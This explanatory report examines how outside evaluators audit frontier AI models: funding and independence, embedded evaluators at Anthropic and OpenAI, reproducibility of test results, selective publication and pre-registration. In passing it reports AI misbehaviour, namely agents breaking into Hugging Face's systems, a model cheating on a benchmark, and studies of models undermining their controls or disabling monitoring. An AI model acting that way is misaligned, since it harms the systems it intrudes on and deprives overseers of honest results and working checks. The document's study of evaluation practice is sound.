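Brundage and colleagues call the usual arrangement "auditee pays" and propose several safeguards for it. An auditor's fee should never depend on the findings. Auditors should disclose their financial ties, and lead auditors should not directly own shares in the developer. People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period. Because there are so few experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs within an audit that someone else leads.

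They also want auditors to avoid relying on one client for too much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but specialist AI evaluators would struggle to meet it. If an evaluator divided its work evenly among the six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation in September 2026, each would provide about 17% of its income.

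Even with these safeguards, the developer still chooses its own auditor, so Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding. The money could come from insurers, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, a central pool run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. There is little evidence on these funding models, and they don't recommend any of them yet, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year.

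They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. However, this also gives an insurer a reason to pay only for assessments of the risks it covers, and some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. A pool run by a regulator would be closest to the Gujarat trial. The trial's flat fee would be fairly easy to copy, but random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organisations do this work and they specialise in different risks.

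### Contracts that forbid testing

A company can also prevent outside evaluation through its licence terms. Ho and colleagues describe a startup that offered a prominent law school one of the first academic licences for its generative AI platform. The terms barred the school from any "test or review" of the system, although the school's staff included experts on AI governance. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations.

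Ho and colleagues suspect the clause may have been standard wording that the startup put in every contract. One case can't show how common such terms are. But if it was standard, other customers have probably signed it without the expertise or bargaining power to object.

Federal guidance from 2025 gives US government agencies more protection by requiring their AI contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation. Ho and colleagues suggest that Congress and the White House budget office go further and make no-testing clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. They advise private buyers to refuse such clauses.

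These remedies would help customers test products they have already bought, but they would not let anyone examine an unreleased model or find out how a developer uses its models internally.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for each leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever other developers did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

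By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. The six researchers got company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues and gave up the right to block METR's reports. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

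OpenAI took longer, and a dispute arose before its programme began. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from employees who think talking to them is dangerous.

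On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from ITPro's summary of that announcement, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and from accounts by two of the evaluators, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

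| Evaluator | Subject of the work at OpenAI | Announced size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Not given |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
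| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not given |

Several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

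OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The agreements differ in who chooses the question. OpenAI selected the training run that METR will examine, but METR can set its own priorities within it, and the largest run is a reasonable place to look for problems. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal might count as evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the prospect of another offer might count against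 it.

### The dispute over dependent evaluators

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

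Critics also worry that when a developer lists respected evaluators as partners, the public may conclude that someone has the risks under control. In their view, the evaluators give developers credibility and draw effort away from regulation, while the developers give up very little.

Evaluators reply that nobody outside a company can study its unreleased models, training records or internal use of AI without its cooperation. Brundage and colleagues, who include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, make the same case and would benefit from more access. The factual point is still hard to dispute. METR marks only three of its model evaluations as done without company involvement, all on DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone could download. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the agents'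 reasoning.

The critics seem right that an evaluator whom the company can ask to leave lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor. The evaluator's findings may still be good evidence, though. The credibility problem is worst when readers learn only that METR or Apollo "was involved". Apollo's agreement lets it explain publicly what it couldn't examine, which at least helps readers judge how much its conclusions cover.

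Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of evaluators, since OpenAI undertook it voluntarily, but he insists that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem fair.

### Independence and scientific evidence

People with an interest in the outcome can still produce scientific evidence. The FBI's fingerprint study is an example, because outsiders could criticize its error counts. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is also useful, despite the company's commercial interest in coding benchmarks, because other engineers can examine the same problems and disagree.

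An independent evaluator can still run a test that proves little. METR took no payment for its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its time-horizon figures were not robust. More independence from OpenAI would not have resolved how to count the model's cheating, and METR might have lost access to the company's own test results, on which its judgement partly relied.

Independence matters most when readers can't check the work. If a developer published its questions, transcripts and scoring rules and kept the model available, a sceptic could rerun the test, and the developer's stake in the result would matter much less. Developers can't publish everything about tests of biological or cyber capabilities, because some of it could help an attacker. Readers then have to trust an evaluator's judgement on choices they can't see. As in Gujarat, they have good reason to ask who chose the evaluator, who pays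 her and whether anyone repeats a sample of her measurements.

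## Reproducibility: what an outsider must be able to repeat

An outsider who doubts a developer's test result can check it by running the developer's own questions and software on the same model, writing new software from the description in the system card, or testing the same conclusion with new questions. Most published AI evaluations leave out details needed even to rerun the same test.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and replicating

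In a *rerun*, an outsider uses the original materials. If a developer reports 41% on a biology test and the outsider gets 60% with the same files and model, chance, a mistake or an undisclosed change affected at least one of the scores. In a *rebuild*, the outsider works only from the written description, and a very different score suggests that the description omits something important. *Replication* uses new tasks to test whether a finding holds beyond the original questions.

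*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) distinguishes reproducibility from replicability. A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results from the same data and code. It is replicable if a new study of the same question, with its own data, gets consistent results. According to the report, scientists who have the original data and code should generally be able to reproduce a computation. A failure to replicate is harder to interpret and can sometimes lead to a discovery.

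ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, used to define the two words the other way round but swapped them to match other fields, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A "Results Replicated" badge on an older computing paper therefore means that another team got the result using the authors' own materials. ACM's badges, listed in sysartifacts' *Badges*, also separate publishing materials from showing that they work. One badge means that a paper's files are in a public archive, another that the files are complete and run properly, and another that a different team has used them to obtain the main results.

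A rebuild doesn't fit neatly under either term. The outsider writes her own software but uses the developer's questions, and ACM now reserves "replicated" for work done with completely independent materials.

ACM asks only that the second team get the same measurement "with stated precision". Stating the precision matters for AI because a model can give different answers to the same question. A model that completed a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts could easily complete it in 5 of the next 10, even if nobody made a mistake. If the developer gives no margin of error, an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether she has found a problem.

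A successful rerun can also repeat a mistake. Anyone who had rerun OpenAI's protein test with the telltale label still in its software would probably have got the same inflated score.

### What a rerun needs

To rerun a test, an outsider has to know several things, including the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model, passes on its actions and determines what it can see of earlier steps.

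| What to report | Details | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and whether refusals and safety filters were active | A developer can change a model without changing its name |
| Tasks and prompts | Every question, with the instructions around it | Small changes in formatting can move scores a lot |
| Tools and harness | What the model could use and what it could remember | A model may fail because it forgets its earlier work |
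| Budget | Time, computing and reasoning effort per attempt | A model that runs out of budget may look incapable |
| Attempts | Number of tries, and whether the score is an average or the best | A 1% chance per try becomes about 98% over 392 tries |
| Scoring | Marking rules, the judge, and how refusals and cheating count | METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours on this choice alone |

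Even the list of tasks can differ between reports that name the same benchmark. OpenAI has reported scores on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

### 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares how many actions the player takes with a human baseline. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

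The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
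|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

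OpenAI had already noticed this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support its point that these settings matter.

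ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things, which seems right. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter shows more of what a model can do with the features its customers may use, so it would usually matter more in a test of a dangerous capability.

If a hacking test gave these same scores and had a danger threshold of 80%, Astra would be below the threshold at every level of effort with the Standard harness and above it at every level with the Provider Adapter. A system card that reported one score without naming the harness would omit the choice that determined the result.

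People overlooked the harness when they reported the real scores. The opening of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without naming the harness. Many news reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

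Reporters could correct the mistake because ARC Prize had published both sets of results. Its testing code is also public, so an outsider can inspect the method and try it on the 25 public games. But ARC Prize doesn't publish the games behind these scores, so an outsider can't fully rerun the test.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Each question concerned the company's leading model as of May 2025.

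| Practice | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Publishes capability evaluations | 12 |
| Releases the code and prompts for repeating them | 2 |
| Tests for risks before release and publishes the results at release | 4 |
| Releases the code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Releases the code and prompts for repeating its tests of safeguards | 0 |
| Reports how far its training data overlap with its test questions | 0 |

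Outsiders could repeat the capability evaluations of only two companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, and the risk evaluations of only IBM. At least six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they number and retire versions of their models, so an outsider may not know whether she is testing the same model.

The average score in the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, several of the others became stricter, and the list of companies changed. Seven companies submitted their own reports in 2025, down from 14 in 2024. However, companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

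*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual scores instead of companies. Its system collects 101,843 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checks which details accompany each result. For ordinary benchmarks, the basic requirement is only two settings, the temperature (how random the model's answers are) and the maximum answer length. For agentic tests, it also includes the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits.

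Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one of these details. For agentic tests, the plan and the limits were always missing. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark reported by both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic details and the developers supplied none.

These figures describe entries in a database, so a setting that a developer mentioned in a footnote may count as missing if nobody entered it. Some reasoning models also don't let users choose a temperature. But the check is lenient in other ways, since a result can pass without reporting the hardware or the random seed.

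Outsiders rarely check these scores. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

### The evidential inversion

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims often have the least reproducible evidence. The paper calls this an "evidential inversion", because in most of machine learning, the more consequential a claim is, the more strongly researchers are expected to share their materials.

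They illustrate it by ranking five kinds of claim. The first is an ordinary image-recognition result, where researchers share code and a fixed test set and little depends on the answer. Scores on general-knowledge exams come next, then pass rates on safety benchmarks, then summaries of red-teaming for chemical or biological weapons. The last is a developer's conclusion about systemic risk, which can influence regulation and whose reproducibility they rate as "near zero".

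The ranking is a judgement about typical examples, not a measurement. The Transparency Index gives it some support, since two companies made their capability evaluations repeatable and only one made its risk evaluations repeatable. (Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 9-point fall in the Index for a weighted average of leading developers, but the Index's headline averages fell by about 17 points.) Evaluation Cards is partly evidence against the ranking, because developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agentic ones. But it covers public results, while the inversion mostly concerns tests that developers keep private.

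### Claim inventories and three tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to set rules for papers that make safety claims. A paper makes such a claim if it concludes that a model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release, but not if it only reports the model's score on a general-knowledge exam. The rules would apply to papers on models above the computing thresholds in EU or Californian law, and to any paper that reports tests for autonomous hacking, self-replication, strategic deception or help with mass-casualty weapons.

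The authors of such a paper would submit a *claim inventory*, which lists each safety claim and the materials that someone would need to check it. For each claim they would also state:

- which version of the model they tested, and whether they had relaxed its refusals
- whether they tested it offline or in live use
- which prompts, scoring, monitoring and other components were in place
- what remains uncertain, such as the judge's error rate or whether the model recognised the test

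They would then assign each claim to a tier, which limits how strongly they may word it.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material misuse, security, privacy or legal risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a stand-in, version identifiers and instructions | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified conclusions |
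| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only |

A developer could still publish a restricted claim, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or that the evidence supports its release. This is the most useful part of the proposal. Developers may have good reasons to keep a test secret, but secrecy doesn't make the test more convincing.

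A panel of five to seven experts would examine the materials for each controlled claim about dangerous capabilities and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether they support the claim. National AI safety institutes, outside evaluators and universities would provide secure facilities. NeurIPS would begin with the claim inventory in the first year, try the panel on at most five papers in the second, and add public labels and penalties in the third.

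### Objections

Some test materials are dangerous, so requiring teams to publish everything would be reckless. The controlled tier mostly solves this problem. Medical ethics boards already review patient records that they can't publish, and software engineers privately share details of security flaws before announcing them. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose logging every access to the materials, forbidding local copies and excluding reviewers with recent financial or research ties to the submitting team.

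But the panel would have little time. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper across all its members, or about 6 to 12 hours each. In that time, a reviewer could read the prompts and check a sample of the scoring, but probably couldn't rerun a long agentic test. A "Confidentially Reviewed" label would therefore mean that experts had inspected the evidence, but not that anyone had reproduced the result.

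The restricted tier also limits alarming claims. If a developer relies on materials it can't show anyone to find that its model is above a danger threshold, it can't present that as an established finding in a paper. It should still act on the result, since a company can reasonably delay a release on evidence that outsiders can't check.

Publishing a harmless test can ruin it for later use. Future models may train on the questions and answers and then score well from memory, which could cause a false alarm in a test of dangerous capabilities. Vishwarupe and colleagues recognise this contamination as a problem for benchmarks, but their tiers don't list it as a reason for controlled review. The tiers do let authors publish a stand-in for the data, so a developer could release some questions, keep the rest for confidential checks and publish those when it retires the test. ARC Prize similarly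 combines public and unpublished games.

Developers also withdraw old models, after which nobody outside the company can run the test again, however good the instructions are. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids this problem as long as someone keeps a copy. For other models, the developer could promise to keep the tested version available to reviewers for a fixed period. It could also save complete transcripts, which would let an outsider check the marking but not whether the model would give the same answers again. Outsiders also can't repeat tests on special versions that refuse fewer requests, because the public never gets access to them.

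Even with full access, a rerun can be expensive. The 12 runs in ARC Prize's table cost about $359,000 in total, more than many university groups could spend to check one result. In 2025, only five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits. Outsiders could save money by rerunning a random sample of tasks, much as the agencies in Gujarat repeated a sample of pollution readings.

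A test that anyone can repeat may still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, but argue that if authors state exactly what they tested, readers can at least trace where the uncertainty comes from.

Developers could also avoid the rules by not submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues think companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers would learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to allow even confidential review. That seems too optimistic, because OpenAI released Astra with a system card, which didn't need a conference's approval. Readers of a system card can still ask which tier each claim would belong to, and give it no more weight than that tier allows.

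### One biological claim in each tier

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, Larch, is below the company's danger threshold for helping novices grow a harmful virus. The developer asked Larch 200 questions about laboratory problems, with relaxed refusals, no tools and one attempt per question. Another AI model judged the answers. Larch scored 28%, and the threshold was 35%.

In the public tier, the developer would release the questions, the judge's instructions and the exact version of Larch. Other teams could repeat the test, give Larch tools or extra attempts, and see whether it stayed below 35%. If the questions were too hazardous to publish, the developer could show them to a panel instead, and claim that Larch was below the threshold under the tested conditions. If the developer refused to show them to a panel, it could write that its internal tests had raised no new concerns,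 but it couldn't cite those tests as evidence that Larch was below the threshold.

The controlled tier would depend heavily on how strict the panel was. In an example submission by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the judge disagreed with human markers on about 8% of 200 sampled prompts, and the imaginary panel still found the threshold claim adequately supported. The same error rate could overturn the result for Larch. If every disagreement were a correct answer that the judge had marked wrong, Larch's true score would be about 36%.

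A careful rerun could settle that point by having people mark the answers again. It still couldn't show that Larch gives novices little help, because it would use the same 200 questions. To show that, another team would need to replicate the finding with new questions, and preferably with novices working on a harmless virus in a real laboratory.

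## Publication: who decides what is reported

An outsider can rerun only published tests. Suppose Larch is exactly at the danger threshold, so each test has an even chance of scoring it below. If the developer runs five independent tests, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will score it below the threshold. The developer could then publish only that test, with all its questions and code, and an outsider who repeated it perfectly would still know nothing about the other four.

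### Who controls each kind of document

| Document | Who can delay it | Who can cut it | Who can suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Authors, reviewers and editors | Authors, and editors as a condition of acceptance | Authors or their sponsor, by never submitting it |
| Audit report on a listed company's accounts | The auditor, or a company that is slow to hand over records | The auditor | Usually nobody, because the law requires the company to publish it |
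| Consultant's report | The client | The client | The client |
| System card | The developer | The developer | The developer, for any test it prefers to leave out |

Most of the power to suppress a study belongs to its authors and whoever pays them, because authors can send a rejected paper to another journal. A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion can look for a new auditor the next year, but it can't rewrite the opinion. A consultant's client usually owns the report and can publish only the most favorable parts.

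An AI developer writes the system card for its own model. It chooses which tests to include and how to describe the results, and it usually publishes the card on the day the model launches. Whether a developer can block an outside evaluator's report depends on their contract. Anthropic can block SecureBio's reports, but not those of METR's embedded team.

### The missing antidepressant trials

Medicine has unusually good evidence about what happens when the people who run studies also decide whether to publish them. To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the disappointing ones, so researchers can compare the FDA's files with the results published in medical journals.

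Erick Turner and colleagues did this for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). The FDA had reviewed 74 trials of these drugs, with 12,564 patients. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* gives the breakdown.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | In journals, matching the FDA's verdict | In journals as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not in journals |
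|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Not positive | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. In the FDA's files, only 38 of the 74 (51%) did. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the files, so the journals overstated it by about a third.

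The journals also distorted comparisons between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) had published results, but 67% of bupropion trials had none. Even a careful reviewer who combined all the published papers would have missed the unpublished results.

Commercial interest probably isn't the only reason negative trials are published less often. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* cites figures for 238 trials funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute, a nonprofit. Researchers published 86% of the positive trials but only 53% of the negative ones.

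### What trial registration changed

To register a trial, researchers describe it in a public database before it starts, including the main outcome they'll use to judge the treatment. If the results are never published or the main outcome changes, outsiders can notice.

The US government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004, a committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would require registration in advance. The next year, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials.

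Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) followed up the 2008 paper by examining 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47%), compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. They overstated the newer drugs' advantage by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs.

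The follow-up's list of trials suggests that registration can help get trials published but can't prevent misleading reports. All 22 trials with a registry number reached a journal, but only 2 of the 8 without one did. Registration may not be the whole reason, since some of the unregistered trials may have been older. Two registered trials of desvenlafaxine were published in a misleading form. Neither had found a significant benefit by itself, but the company's paper pooled them, used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, and opened with a significant combined result. The separate results began on the fifth page of the results section.

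Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have too. Enforcement was weak. The government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected, and many journals that officially required registration kept publishing trials registered late or not at all.

### Registering an AI evaluation in advance

AI has no public file comparable to the FDA's, so nobody can count the missing safety tests. Advance registration would create part of one. Before testing a model, a developer would record:

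- which version of the model counts, if it plans to test several
- which tasks it will use, with what tools, computing budget and number of attempts
- how it will score refusals, cheating and faulty tasks
- which scores would lead to which conclusions
- a commitment to report every registered test, including any it abandons

The developer could give a sensitive plan to a government institute instead of publishing it. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file. The hash would later prove that nobody had altered the plan, and it would not reveal the questions.

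*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. Under one criterion, the developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full marks, it must also say whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside body.

In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer registers how it will interpret scores on a multiple-choice test. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, so further tests would be needed. The developer thus acknowledges, before seeing any results, that the test is better at ruling out this dangerous skill than at confirming it.

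Scoring rules would benefit most from registration. OpenAI counted refusals in two ways on GPT-6 Astra's tacit-knowledge test and published both scores, one above the threshold and one below. A developer that had not registered a scoring rule could publish only the score it preferred.

Registering a rule doesn't make it a good one. If METR had registered its usual practice of counting cheating as failure, it would have had a single official time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no better reason to believe it. METR was right to publish the other two calculations. A registration system should allow extra analyses as long as the evaluator labels them as additions to the plan.

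Elicitation is harder to plan. Good testers read the model's transcripts and improve their prompts when they see that it misunderstood the instructions, so they can't register the final prompt in advance. They can still set aside some tasks for developing prompts, keep the rest for the official score and decide beforehand how much effort to spend.

Developers may also object that they judge risk from many kinds of evidence, which no formula can combine. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, accept that this approach can be justified. They propose that developers register an *indicative* set of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, but remain free to reach a different conclusion if they explain why. This is much weaker than a binding rule, but readers could at least see when a developer had changed its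 mind.

A developer should act on a dangerous result even if it didn't plan to test for it. If a tester happens to find that a model can disable its own monitoring, the developer shouldn't ignore the finding just because no one registered a hypothesis about it.

### What AI evaluation reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. Some came from developers and others from outside evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

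| What the report disclosed | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Their access to the model, computing resources or time | 7 |
| A way for readers to send feedback or corrections | 5 |
| Whether anyone reviewed or quality-checked the report before publication | 4 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 |
| When the results would go out of date | 0 |

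Even the three reports that covered selection, conflicts or contracts mostly described the people who took the tests for comparison, not the evaluators. The lack of expiry conditions matters because developers keep changing their models. A report could state, for example, that its results no longer apply once the developer substantially retrains the model or gives it new tools.

Outside evaluators didn't always disclose more than developers. Staufer and colleagues scored reports from 0 to 2, only on how fully they describe the work. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 received the highest average score, 1.44, while METR's three reports scored between 0.78 and 0.89. The scores are rough and predate the AEF-1 disclosure standard.

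Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade three developers' reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their main models.

Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, so Reed and colleagues counted 23. At least one of the three reports fully met 8 of these for some test, and at least one partly met another 8. None met the remaining 7, even in part. For instance, none gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or the results that would have overturned its conclusions.

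Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a version of VCT, SecureBio's virology test, the same as the older o1. In that version, the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, which requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI named the format in its report but didn't warn readers that the choice might affect the comparison.

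Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors the model. The same score can be both an improvement on the developer's last model and close to expert level, but readers learn much about risk only from the comparison with experts.

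Reed, McCaslin and Righetti assessed other people's work using STREAM, a rubric they had helped write. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They covered only three reports, which can't represent the whole industry, and developers may have improved since.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades the reporting of tests, not the tests themselves. A developer could get full marks for an excellent description of a useless test. The developer can also withhold dangerous details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report. A good STREAM score therefore means outsiders have what they need to criticise the evaluation.

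### METR's terms with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report and released it in May.

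In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the organisation explains who controlled the text.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, then made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval, so this arrangement gave it more independence.

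A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges removing some interesting supporting details without marking where.

*Withdrawal.* A company could leave without any public announcement, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

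Because of the withdrawal clause, readers can't tell from the report whether a fifth company took part and then left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look better than it is, as the published trials did for antidepressants. There is no evidence that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it. METR could reduce the problem by publishing the number of companies that start each assessment, though with so few leading developers, readers might guess who had left.

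METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. This is normal editing, but METR doesn't say whether it applied the same test to flattering claims.

METR stands by its conclusions and says it knows of no important redactions beyond those it noted. This assurance has some value because METR saw the original material. METR also says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments. These publication terms are still better than those for most system cards, because someone other than the developer wrote the report and told readers what the developers could remove.

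### Published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside body can also publish a critique of a report that the developer wrote itself. METR lists three such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, meaning the risk that a model might work against the people using it. In March 2026 it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reviewed the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report.

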